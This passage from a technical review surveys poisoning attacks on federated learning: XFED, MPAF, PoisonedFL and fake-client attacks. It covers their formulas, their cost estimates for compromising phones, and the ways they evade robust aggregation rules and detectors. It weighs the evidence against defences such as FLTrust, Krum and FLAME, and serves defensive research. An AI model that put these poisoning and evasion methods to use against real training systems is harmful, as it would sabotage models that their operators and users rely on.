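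The prediction matters most when there are few malicious clients. An estimate from the malicious clients' data gets worse as $m$ shrinks, but every client has access to past global models, so the prediction is as good with one malicious client as with twenty.

With 20 percent malicious clients, this attack did more damage than both Min-Max and Min-Sum in 20 of 24 combinations of rule and dataset. Zhang and colleagues report impact as a share of the original accuracy. Converted to percentage points, their attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 37.8 points under Krum, 48.7 under the trimmed mean and 8.2 under DnC. On EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters with heterogeneous data across clients, accuracy under DnC fell by 15.7 points. The attack was not designed for DnC, so a tailored version might do more damage. All the attacks weakened when the server sampled clients, as in the tests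 by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr.

A second version of the attack lowers accuracy by an amount the attacker chooses. When the target was a drop of 5 points, the actual drop was within one point of the target for seven of the nine rules tested. An operator could easily mistake such a small loss for ordinary variation in training.

### Centered clipping fails with very few malicious clients

*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested some of the rules that researchers had proposed to withstand these attacks. Its main target for untargeted attacks was centered clipping, from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. As Yang and colleagues describe the rule, the server shortens every update longer than a threshold $\tau$ to length $\tau$ and averages the results. The attacker takes a benign update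 and pushes it along the inverse sign until its length reaches $\tau$, so that clipping leaves it unchanged.

The table gives the accuracy in percent with $\tau=10$ and an attacker who knows the threshold and the benign updates. On FEMNIST, the server also used bucketing, which averages random groups of updates before clipping them to reduce the differences between clients.

| Dataset | No attack | 2% malicious | 5% | 10% | 20% |
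|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 84 | 74 | 72 | 58 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66 | 64 | 45 | 11 | 11 |
| FEMNIST, with bucketing | 92 | 83 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The attacker can do more damage by ignoring the clipping threshold $\tau$. Centered clipping shortens long updates but never discards them, so a very long malicious update still enters the average at length $\tau$, pointing almost entirely in the harmful direction. When the attacker assumed a threshold of 100 instead of 10, one malicious client out of 50 (2 percent) reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10 percent. The results seem noisy, however, because the same attack left 32 percent accuracy when 5 percent of clients were malicious.

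A lower threshold limits the damage, but it can also stop the model from learning. With $\tau=0.1$, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on Fashion-MNIST, even with 20 percent malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the same threshold gave 12 percent accuracy without any attack.

Bucketing may have made attacks more damaging on FEMNIST by spreading each malicious update over a group. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had seen the same effect with resampling, a similar step, which raised the attack impact on the trimmed mean from 24 to 70 points.

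Against some other new rules, Yang and colleagues planted backdoors instead. One of these rules averages the $n-m$ updates that lie closest together, after each client has smoothed its updates over several rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor worked on 1 percent of inputs with 10 percent malicious clients and on 99 percent with 20 percent, so the rule failed somewhere between these two shares, well below one half.

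### XFED: attackers who do not coordinate

In all the attacks described so far, the malicious clients pool their data or send copies of one vector. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers malicious clients that run the same program but never communicate. Each one knows only its own data and the global models it has received.

Every malicious client $i$ first trains an honest local model $w_i$, then sends

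$$w_i' = w_i-\mu\,\frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert}=\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{\lVert w_i\rVert}\Big)w_i .$$

As long as $\mu$ is smaller than the length of $w_i$, this shrinks all the model's weights towards zero by the same factor. The clients don't need to agree on a direction, because they all start from the same global model. Their local models, and therefore their attacks, point in almost the same direction.

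Each client chooses $\mu$ from the changes in the global model over recent rounds (eight by default). For each parameter, it takes the median change and adds four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the changes vary. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. Mouri and colleagues argue that the steps of the global model are about as large as the differences between benign models, so a push of this size should not look unusual.

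The table gives the impact in percentage points when 20 percent of clients are malicious. In the last column, the server samples 100 of 10,000 clients per round.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | Purchase, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 51.2 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 21.9 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 63.2 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
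| SignGuard | 81.2 | 28.4 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 67.5 | 52.9 | 71.0 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.9 |

Clipped clustering, SignGuard and FLAME are newer defences that look for a majority group of similar updates and average the updates in it. All three rely on an honest majority, but on MNIST the attack broke them with 5 percent malicious clients. They did worse in that test than the median and the trimmed mean, which limit how far the attacker can move each parameter. The newer defences limit only the overall length of an update, if anything, and they average every update that passes the filter.

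The attack's form may also help it evade these filters, because multiplying a model by a constant changes neither the signs of its weights nor its angle to other models. SignGuard compares signs and, according to Yang and colleagues, FLAME compares angles. An XFED variant that pushes along the inverse sign does change the angle, and FLAME lost only 3.4 points to it on MNIST.

With SignGuard on Purchase with sampling, the impact rose from 22.47 points with 5 percent malicious clients to 73.22 with 20 percent. (A table for the same setting gives 72.82 instead of 73.22.) Accuracy without an attack was 74.68 percent, so the attack with 20 percent malicious clients removed almost all of it. At 100 clients per round, these shares mean about 5 and 20 malicious clients in each sample.

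Sampling made the attack stronger against most of these defences but weakened the attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. Sample size probably explains much of this difference. With 20 percent malicious clients and a sample of 100, the chance that a round has no attackers is about 2 in 10 billion, although Mouri and colleagues suggest that this may happen in some rounds. The share of attackers varies far more in a sample of 10. The studies also measure impact differently. Mouri and colleagues average the accuracy over the last tenth of training, so a late collapse counts in full, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the best model from any round.

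Some of the XFED results need confirmation. When Mouri and colleagues multiplied the median absolute deviation by 100 instead of four, the impact on plain averaging fell from 81 to 10 points. Plain averaging filters nothing, so a much larger perturbation should not do less harm. The FLAME results also conflict with earlier work. Yang and colleagues report that an untargeted attack based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's framework failed completely against FLAME, but Mouri and colleagues measured losses of 20 to 28 points from Min-Max on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both studies used. Mouri and colleagues describe FLAME as filtering by distance, not angle, so the two studies may have tested different defences under the same name.

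FLTrust, which relies on the server's own trusted data, was the most robust defence, even with 30 percent malicious clients. Its protection depends on the quality of that data. When 90 percent of the trusted examples came from a single class, accuracy on Purchase without an attack fell from 73.9 to 60.2 percent, and the impact of the attack rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points. For servers without trusted data, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum as long as fewer than 20 percent of clients are malicious. Multi-Krum lost less accuracy than the median and the trimmed mean in most of their tests, but its collapse on FEMNIST makes it a risky choice when client data is heterogeneous.

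## Deployed systems: how many clients an attacker could control

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning to predict the next word and has about a billion installations. An attacker would need to control 250 million phones to have 25 percent of its clients, and 490 million to reach the 49 percent that the median tolerates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) uses Gboard as an example in arguing that research on poisoning mostly studies attackers who could not exist in practice. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also co-wrote the Cronus study, which gave the attacker as many clients as each aggregation rule tolerates. The paper's other two authors were at Google, so they had direct knowledge of deployed systems but also an interest in the answer.

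### The cost of taking over phones

A model-poisoning attacker must break into a phone's software to control what the phone sends to the server. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to do this on a large scale. The attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hacked phones (a botnet), or build a new botnet by exploiting a popular app. At that price, buying 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion.

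The attacker must then hide the compromise from anti-malware software and from services such as Android's SafetyNet, which checks devices for tampering, and would need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients more easily, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

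The paper compares its estimates for deployed systems with the settings that earlier studies of untargeted attacks used.

| | Cross-device systems | Cross-silo systems | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 1,000 to 10 billion | 2 to 100 | 50 to 100 |
| Clients per round | A small fraction | All | All |
| Malicious clients, model poisoning | Up to 0.01% | Judged impractical | 20 to 50% |

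For data poisoning in cross-device systems, the paper allows up to 0.1 percent of clients to be malicious, because the attacker only has to change the data on a phone, not break into its software. For Gboard, 0.01 percent of clients is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy.

These percentages come from published descriptions of federated systems and discussions among experts, and the paper gives no count of hacked phones to support them. They also can't apply to systems of every size. In a system with 1,000 phones, 0.01 percent is a tenth of a phone, and a single attacker who joins with their own phone controls 0.1 percent of the system's phones.

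### What such small shares did to accuracy

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated systems with 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 5,000 on Purchase and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, all with heterogeneous data. The server sampled 50 clients per round on FEMNIST and 25 on the other two.

They also designed stronger attacks. Their model-poisoning attack changes the global model's parameters to increase the loss on the malicious clients' data, then rescales the update to get past the server's rule. Their data-poisoning attack gives each malicious client a large set of examples with false labels, because more false data produces a larger and more harmful update. On FEMNIST, each malicious client had 20,000 such examples, compared with about 20 examples for a benign client.

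The paper's introduction gives these accuracies, in percent, for plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning, instead of 10 and 2. Swapping the two attacks would not reconcile the figures. The model-poisoning results for the other datasets are hard to interpret too, since 0.01 percent is half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10, and the paper doesn't explain how it simulated a fraction of a client.

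### Is plain averaging "highly robust"?

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from these results that plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. Their comparison is with the common claim that a single malicious client prevents averaging from converging at all, and a model with 73.4 percent accuracy is better than that. But a ten-point loss on FEMNIST raises the error rate from 16.6 to 26.6 percent, a relative increase of 60 percent. They also argue that an attack that lowers FEMNIST accuracy from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent would matter in production, because a competitor could benefit from it. By that standard, a system that loses ten points is not robust, and even a five-point loss would be a problem.

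The paper's accuracy measure makes averaging look even better. It uses the best global model from any round, as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did in their earlier work. Against averaging, the attacker multiplies the malicious update by a huge number, such as $10^{20}$, and the paper states that the model stops learning once the server selects one malicious client. The reported accuracy is therefore that of the best model before the server first selects a malicious client.

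On FEMNIST, 0.01 percent of 34,000 clients is about three. With 50 clients per round, the server picks at least one of the three in about 0.44 percent of rounds. Over 500 rounds, there is an 89 percent chance that it picks one at least once, which would make the final model useless. After noticing the failure, an operator could go back to an earlier model, but the attacker would still be in the system.

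Larger rounds are more likely to include a malicious client. According to the paper, deployed systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, about 39 percent of rounds that size include at least one, and the attacker would probably ruin the model within the first few rounds.

Cao and Gong (2022) make a similar objection in *MPAF*. They argue that robustness concerns the worst case, and that a malicious client can do serious damage if the server selects it near the end of training. They concede that such a late selection is unlikely when few clients are malicious. In the FEMNIST experiment, however, the client doesn't have to be selected that late, because the model can't recover from an earlier attack either.

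### Simple defences work at these shares

The evidence for robust rules is much stronger. Most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point under Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and norm bounding when 1 percent of clients were malicious, which is a hundred times the paper's limit for model poisoning. Like centered clipping, norm bounding limits every update to a length of $\tau$ before averaging, so one malicious client among 50 can contribute at most $\tau/50$ to the average.

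Sampling explains much of this result. When 1 percent of clients are malicious, a round of 50 includes half a malicious client on average, and only about 1.4 percent of rounds include three or more, so the malicious share in a round is almost never near the rules' limits.

In a longer test, 0.1 percent of clients attacked for 5,000 rounds. The model lost no accuracy under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and less than 5 points under norm bounding. This is evidence that a small group could not gradually defeat a robust rule, although attacks developed later are better at accumulating damage over many rounds.

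Norm bounding is also about as fast as averaging. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which for 5,000 clients means computing about 12.5 million distances between vectors that may have millions of parameters. With 10 percent malicious clients, norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST and about as well on CIFAR-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that deployed systems don't need the more complicated rules.

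For data poisoning, they recommend limiting how many examples each client may train on. The server cannot see how much data a client has, but the genuine app can enforce the limit because a data-poisoning attacker doesn't control the phone's software. The limit would not stop an attacker who has modified the app.

### Fake clients need no hacked phones

All these cost estimates are for taking over genuine devices. Cao and Gong reply that an attacker can create fake clients instead. Free emulators let one computer run several simulated Android phones, and the attacker fully controls each one without having to evade anti-malware software.

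Fake clients have no genuine training data, which most earlier attacks need in order to estimate the benign updates. MPAF, the attack that Cao and Gong propose, uses only the global model that the server sends out. The attacker picks a base model $w'$ with low accuracy, for instance one with random parameters. In every round, each fake client sends

$$u=\lambda\,(w'-w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\lambda$ is a large number, one million by default. The update points from the current model towards the bad one.

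Cao and Gong describe the aim as making the global model imitate the base model, but with plain averaging and $\lambda$ at one million the attack does something cruder. In their main setting for MNIST there are 1,000 genuine and 100 fake clients, and the server multiplies the average update by 0.01. The fake clients therefore move the model by

$$0.01\times10^6\times\frac{100}{1100}\approx909$$

times the distance to the base model. The model shoots far past its target and becomes useless for that reason. Against the median or the trimmed mean, the size of $\lambda$ hardly matters once the malicious values lie outside the benign range. The attack then pushes each parameter to one side, like the attack of Fang and colleagues, but in a direction that depends on the base model.

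Cao and Gong count fake clients as a percentage of genuine ones, so their 10 percent is 9.1 percent of all clients and their 25 percent is 20 percent. With 1 percent fake clients, MPAF reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Purchase. Under the trimmed mean on Purchase, MPAF lowered accuracy by 32 points with 10 percent fake clients and 49 points with 25 percent. Two simpler attacks, which sent random noise or reversed the previous change to the global model, lowered accuracy by at most 4 points with 10 percent. MPAF's effect changed little as the share of clients sampled by the server varied from 1 to 100 percent.

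Norm bounding helped only partly. On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean reached 85 percent accuracy without an attack and 68 percent under MPAF with the best norm threshold. Lower thresholds shortened so many benign updates that the model learned less even without an attack.

The server in these tests knew how many clients were fake and configured the trimmed mean accordingly, so a wrong assumption about that number did not cause the defense to fail. The attack also succeeded well below the rule's limit of one half. But 10 percent is a thousand times the share of compromised phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical, so the result is relevant to deployed systems only if attackers can add fake clients on that scale.

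### A few real clients make the fake ones more dangerous

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares attacks that use fake clients, compromised clients and a mixture of both. In the mixed attack, the attacker compromises a few genuine clients and trains an image generator on their data. The fake clients then train on the generated images, which gives the attacker estimates of benign updates. The attacker uses these estimates to calculate a malicious update with Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's method.

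The table shows the attack impact on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10 percent of all clients are malicious. The fake clients use MPAF, and the mixed attack has one compromised client and 110 fake ones.

| Rule | Fake only | Mixed | Compromised only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 49.3 |
| Norm bounding, $\tau=0.5$ | 26.3 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
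| Estimated cost | $112 | $111 | $10,000 |

Against the median and the trimmed mean, one compromised client was nearly as useful to the attacker as 100. That client had only one picture of an aeroplane and no examples of three of the ten classes. Multi-Krum discarded most of the MPAF updates because they were far from the benign ones, but it accepted many of the better disguised updates in the mixed attack.

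The attack needed the image generator to have a large impact. When the attacker took over five clients and copied their data to 106 fake ones, the impact was 5 to 11 points, compared with 34 to 56 points with generated images. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that copied data produces updates too similar to one another, so the attacker has little idea how far a malicious update can deviate from the benign ones.

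Norm bounding had a different weakness. Late in training, benign updates become shorter than the threshold, while malicious ones stay exactly at it. Each malicious client then has more influence than a benign one, and this influence grows as the model converges. A lower threshold reduces the problem, but on CIFAR-10, lowering it from $\tau=2$ to $\tau=0.5$ also reduced accuracy without an attack from 83.7 percent to 78.9 percent.

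The same attacks did much less damage on FEMNIST. With 10 percent malicious clients, accuracy under the median fell by 2.5 points with fake clients, 4.7 with the mixture and 6.0 with compromised clients. Even with 30 percent fake clients, it fell by less than 10 points.

The cost estimates depend heavily on two assumptions. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application. An attacker who needs 100 compromised clients must then buy 10,000 hacked devices, while fake clients can run on any device. The second assumption accounts for the whole hundredfold difference in cost. If half of all devices ran the application, which is conceivable for a popular keyboard, compromised clients would cost only twice as much as fake ones.

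Costs also grow with the size of the system. The $112 attack targets a system with 1,000 genuine clients. At the same price per device, an attacker would need about 111 million fake clients, costing about $111 million, to control 10 percent of all clients in a system with a billion genuine ones.

### PoisonedFL: pushing the same way in every round

One weakness of MPAF is that it pulls the model towards a fixed point, so the direction of the pull reverses when a parameter passes that point. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) gives such reversals as the main reason earlier attacks fail against robust rules. (This is not the Xie who wrote *Fall of Empires*.) On MNIST with the trimmed mean, more than 35 percent of the signs in MPAF's malicious update changed from each round to the next. For the attack of Fang and colleagues,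 only about 10 percent changed in the first 1,000 rounds, when the attack did serious damage. That share later rose above 40 percent, and the model recovered.

Keeping the attack's direction consistent matters because training lasts so many rounds. An attacker who moves a parameter by one unit in the same direction for 6,000 rounds shifts it by 6,000 units, whereas choosing the direction at random each round typically shifts it by only about $\sqrt{6000}\approx77$ units.

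The attack that Xie, Fang and Gong propose, PoisonedFL, therefore chooses a random direction once and never changes it. Let $s$ be a vector that contains $+1$ or $-1$ for each parameter. Every fake client sends

$$u_t=\lambda_t\,(v_t\odot s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors parameter by parameter. The vector $v_t$ has length 1 and no negative entries, and determines how hard to push each parameter relative to the others. The number $\lambda_t$ sets the overall size. The direction is not designed to be harmful, but moving a model far enough in any random direction ruins it.

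The attacker has to choose $v_t$ and $\lambda_t$ without seeing any benign update.

1. To find $v_t$, the attacker takes the last change in the global model, subtracts the fake clients' previous update after scaling it to the same length, and ignores the signs of the result. This gives a rough estimate of how large the benign updates are in each parameter.
2. To find $\lambda_t$, the attacker multiplies the length of the last global change by a factor $c_t$, which starts at 8.
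3. The attacker checks how the global model has moved over the last 50 rounds and counts the parameters that moved in the direction given by $s$. If the server had filtered out the attack, about half would match by chance. If the count is not clearly above half, the attacker multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, but never lets it fall below 0.5.

The check is very sensitive. In a model with a million parameters, about 501,200 matches are enough to pass it at the attack's 1 percent significance level. The attacker can therefore find out whether the defence is working just by watching the global model.

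### Results for PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, 16.7 percent of the total. The server sampled 10 percent of clients per round. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points, first for PoisonedFL and then for MPAF.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 55.5 / 26.6 | 53.8 / 20.6 | 61.6 / 8.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.3 / 33.1 | 45.5 / 26.7 | 49.7 / 15.9 |
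| Multi-Krum | 55.3 / 0.0 | 62.5 / 1.0 | 69.6 / 0.3 |
| Norm bounding | 55.0 / 55.0 | 62.5 / 17.8 | 69.4 / 61.1 |
| FLTrust | 54.0 / −0.8 | 45.8 / 2.0 | 75.0 / 0.2 |
| FLAME | 42.6 / −0.5 | 15.8 / −0.3 | 67.7 / −0.9 |

On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing, or close to it, under five of the six defences. The result for FLTrust is surprising, because it uses trusted data on the server and was the most robust defence against XFED. On Purchase, FLTrust gave malicious updates about as much weight on average as benign ones (0.008 and 0.007). Another defence, FLDetector, looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. The fake clients' updates were consistent, so it classified them all as benign.

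On CIFAR-10, adding 60 fake clients to the 1,200 genuine ones was enough to break every defence tested except Multi-Krum and FLAME. The fake clients made up less than 5 percent of all clients, about a tenth of the share that the median tolerates.

These impacts are measured on the final model. Shejwalkar and colleagues and Mozaffari and colleagues measure impact on the best model instead, which would make a slow attack look weaker. An operator who regularly tested the model would see its accuracy falling and could stop training. This would limit the damage to users, but training would still have failed, and the attacker's stated aim is denial of service.

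Xie and colleagues also tested defences designed for their own attack. A server can look for clients whose updates rarely change sign, but the attacker can avoid detection by reversing the signs of about 8 percent of the entries in its updates and making those entries tiny. The server can also look for clients that send identical updates, but the attacker can add random noise. In both cases the model's accuracy still ended up close to random guessing. Scaling down the total change to the model at the end of training helped a little, but the change was still in the wrong direction.

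They also tested whether older attacks could work without data from compromised clients. Using a reconstruction method from earlier work, they generated artificial images resembling the genuine data from the global models of the first 40 rounds. A classifier trained on these images recognised 90 percent of real MNIST digits. With these images, the older attacks were usually somewhat weaker than with genuine updates and far weaker than PoisonedFL.

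### Would a deployed system admit fake clients?

The dispute about what share of clients an attacker could realistically control depends mainly on whether the attacker can register fake clients in large numbers. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that deployed systems have adequate protection against this. They argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before it uses federated learning. As an example, they cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. This shows that a large company can detect fake accounts, but also that attackers can create them in enormous numbers.

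Mozaffari and colleagues accept that attackers cannot add many fake clients to Gboard or Siri. They cite *Back to the Drawing Board* for a thorough discussion of this, but that paper assumes the systems are protected and does not test it. Mozaffari and colleagues consider fake clients a more realistic threat to applications built on third-party software. Xie and colleagues, however, give Google's next-word prediction as an example of a system that an attacker could join using emulators. None of these papers reports a poisoning attack on a deployed system or tests whether one would accept an emulated phone.

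The size of the system matters as much as its security. Suppose an attacker manages to register 10,000 fake clients.

| Genuine clients | Fake share of all clients |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% |
| 1 million | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.001% |

The same attacker could overwhelm any aggregation rule in a new app with a few thousand users but would control only a tiny share of Gboard's clients. Tests in which about half the clients are malicious are relevant to small, open systems, and tests at or below 1 percent are relevant to very large ones. The experiments with fake clients used 1,000 to 3,400 genuine clients, so they are closest to the small systems.

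Malicious clients may also make up a different share of each round than of all registered clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that benign and malicious phones drop out equally often. But an emulated phone never runs out of battery or loses its connection, so fake clients could be overrepresented if the server picks from currently available devices.

### Cross-silo systems

In a cross-silo system, one institution can be a large share of the clients. A single malicious hospital is 33 percent of the clients if three hospitals train a model together, and 10 percent if ten do. To tolerate one malicious institution, the median requires at least three participants, Krum at least five and Bulyan at least seven.

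An attacker therefore needs few clients to reach a large share, but each client is much harder to control. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that banks and hospitals run professionally maintained software and have contracts with one another. An outside attacker would have to break in and stay undetected during training, and an institution that attacked its partners would risk legal action. Participants know one another, so an attacker cannot use an emulator to add fake hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is not a practical threat to these systems, and test only data poisoning.

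In those tests, malicious users gave false data to the institutions. The users were either spread evenly over 50 institutions or concentrated in a few, and accuracy hardly changed even under plain averaging. In the paper's example of the concentrated case, 50 malicious users are all customers of one institution, which therefore trains only on false data but is just one of 50 clients. The paper did not test a federation of three or five hospitals, which would have far less benign data to counteract one such institution.

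The case against model poisoning is reasonable but not backed by data. It also assumes that the attacker must stay in the system for a long time, which is true of attacks that depend on small repeated changes, but one false update in the last round is enough against plain averaging. The same paper introduces federated learning as a way for parties that don't trust one another, such as competing banks, to train a model together. A contract discourages a bank from sabotaging the model, but a small loss of accuracy would be hard to trace to one participant.

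Xie and colleagues agree that both compromising an institution and registering a fake one are difficult, and leave a realistic model of such attackers to future work. Most of the experiments in the previous sections used 20 to 100 clients that all took part in every round, as institutions do, but gave the attacker a share of the clients that is easier to imagine among anonymous phones. In the Cronus study's test on SVHN, for instance, 31 malicious clients faced 32 benign ones, which in a federation of hospitals would mean 31 hospitals working together to ruin the model.

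## Benchmarks and reviews: how studies choose the number of malicious clients

Tests of robust rules often make 20 percent of the clients malicious, whatever number each rule tolerates. In their review *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) call this "a common benchmark" and use it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. They cite four precedents. Cao and Gong co-wrote three of them, including *FLTrust* and the paper by Fang and colleagues. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who also co-wrote the review, wrote the fourth. The review does not derive the figure from any rule's breakdown point or from an estimate of how many clients an attacker could control. In 2026, Mouri and colleagues still used 20 percent for their main XFED results.

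With 50 clients, 20 percent is close to Bulyan's limit but less than half of Krum's or the median's.

Papers also differ in what the percentage refers to. Xie and colleagues, like Cao and Gong, count fake clients as a percentage of genuine clients, not of all clients. The gap between the two percentages widens as the number of fake clients grows. At the maximum the median can tolerate, there are 99 fake clients for every 100 genuine ones, so fake clients equal 99 percent of the genuine clients but make up 49.7 percent of all clients.

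### Pitfalls in 50 defence papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six pitfalls in how they test them:

- datasets on which almost any defence looks good
- the same data distribution on every client
- slow-converging training algorithms
- a limited range of federated systems
- naive attacks
- unfair metrics

About 30 percent of the papers used only MNIST, and 40 percent relied on simple attacks such as label flipping. None of the six pitfalls is directly about the number of malicious clients, although the review notes that a large cross-device system limits how many clients an attacker can control.

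The first and fifth pitfalls matter even in a test at the tolerated maximum, because a large number of malicious clients does not make up for an easy dataset or a weak attack. In the Cronus study, Krum lost only 3.4 points on MNIST with the maximum number of malicious clients it tolerates.

The review also classifies defences by what the server knows about the clients' data and updates. It has no category for whether the server knows how many clients are malicious, although several rules depend on that number.

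Benchmarks that run many attacks and defences under the same conditions avoid some of these problems and can overturn earlier claims. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, found that several popular attacks and defences did worse than their original papers had reported.

### A benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of untargeted attacks. It tested eight model-poisoning attacks, six backdoor attacks and label flipping against 17 defences. Each pair ran on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with homogeneous and heterogeneous data, and with each client doing either one training step or several passes over its data per round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients took part in every round.

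The main tests appear to have used 24 malicious clients out of 50 on MNIST, the most the median tolerates, and 4 out of 20 on CIFAR-10, the most Bulyan tolerates. For some of the rules, the table gives the number of malicious clients tolerated and the average accuracy in percent under model poisoning.

| Rule | Tolerates, of 50 | MNIST, apparently 24 malicious | Tolerates, of 20 | CIFAR-10, apparently 4 malicious |
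|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 62.4 | 0 | 57.2 |
| Krum | 23 | 58.4 | 8 | 60.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 23 | 57.2 | 8 | 64.6 |
| Bulyan | 11 | 56.4 | 4 | 63.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 59.1 | 9 | 61.8 |
| Median | 24 | 72.5 | 9 | 68.8 |
| DnC | 24 | 83.3 | 9 | 69.8 |
| FLTrust | No fixed limit | 92.0 | No fixed limit | 72.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that FLTrust, DnC, the median and FLAME are the best defences against model poisoning. FLTrust had an advantage because the server's trusted data came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

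Plain averaging did better than Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean on MNIST, but worse than all four on CIFAR-10. The number of malicious clients may explain much of this difference. On MNIST, 24 of the 50 clients were malicious, which is more than twice as many as Bulyan tolerates and one more than Krum and Multi-Krum tolerate. Bulyan's low score there therefore does not contradict its guarantee. But the datasets and networks also differ, and the benchmark can't separate their effect from that of the malicious share.

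Heterogeneous data made the MNIST results much worse. When clients took one step per round, the median's average accuracy fell from 91.9 percent with homogeneous data to 52.3 percent, and the trimmed mean's fell from 72.6 to 39.8. Of the rules in the table, only FLTrust still performed well, falling from 95.4 to 88.3. These drops are consistent with theory, since with 24 malicious clients out of 50, no algorithm has a guarantee once the dissimilarity $B$ reaches about 0.29. These clients' data probably differed by more than that.

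### The number of malicious clients also changes the ranking of attacks

Gaussian noise, sign flipping and the attack of Fang and colleagues did the most damage on average across all settings. The result for Gaussian noise is surprising because robust rules are supposed to remove random noise. But the ranking averages over all the defences, so an attack can score well by ruining the weak ones, which makes the ranking useless to an attacker who faces one particular defence.

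The small shift from *A Little Is Enough* lowered average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1 to 57.6 percent, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2 to 70.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop on CIFAR-10 to the small $z$ that the attack's formula gives there, and conclude that the attack does not adapt to different datasets. But the formula, which they print in its corrected form, depends only on the total number of clients and the number of malicious ones, not on the dataset.

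The formula gives $z\approx1.43$ for MNIST, where 24 of 50 clients were malicious, and $z\approx0.16$ for CIFAR-10, where 4 of 20 were. The attack was about nine times as strong on MNIST because a larger share of the clients was malicious. With 9 of 20 clients malicious on CIFAR-10, $z$ would have been about 0.91, and the attack might have ranked much higher.

### Raising the share from 10 to 48 percent

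Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients on MNIST, using 5, 10 and 24 out of 50. They kept only four defences and the three attacks they had ranked highest. As the number of malicious clients rose from 5 to 24, accuracy fell by about 35 percent under Krum, 20 percent under FLAME and 1 percent under FLTrust and DnC.

The study takes Krum's result as evidence that it can't handle too many malicious clients. This is true, but the last point of the test has 24 malicious clients out of 50, one more than Krum's condition allows, so it lies just outside the guarantee. A test with 23 would have shown whether Krum fails within the guarantee.

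The result for DnC is new evidence, since its inventors had tested it only with 20 percent malicious clients, but it is weaker than it looks because none of the three attacks targets DnC. Two of them, Gaussian noise and sign flipping, produce distant updates that DnC detects easily. In the main MNIST tests, which included Min-Max and the small shift, DnC averaged only 66.1 percent with heterogeneous data and one step per round. The benchmark did not include the attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed for DnC.

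In backdoor attacks, by contrast, raising the malicious share left accuracy on normal inputs almost unchanged but increased the backdoors' success rate by about 4 to 37 percent. The best aggregation rules also differed between the two kinds of attack. Krum let backdoors succeed on an average of 9 percent of inputs on CIFAR-10, compared with 54.5 percent for the median, although the median did better against untargeted attacks. A ranking of rules against one kind of attack at one malicious share is therefore weak evidence of how they rank against the other kind.

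### ByzFL: a sweep with the worst result over several attacks

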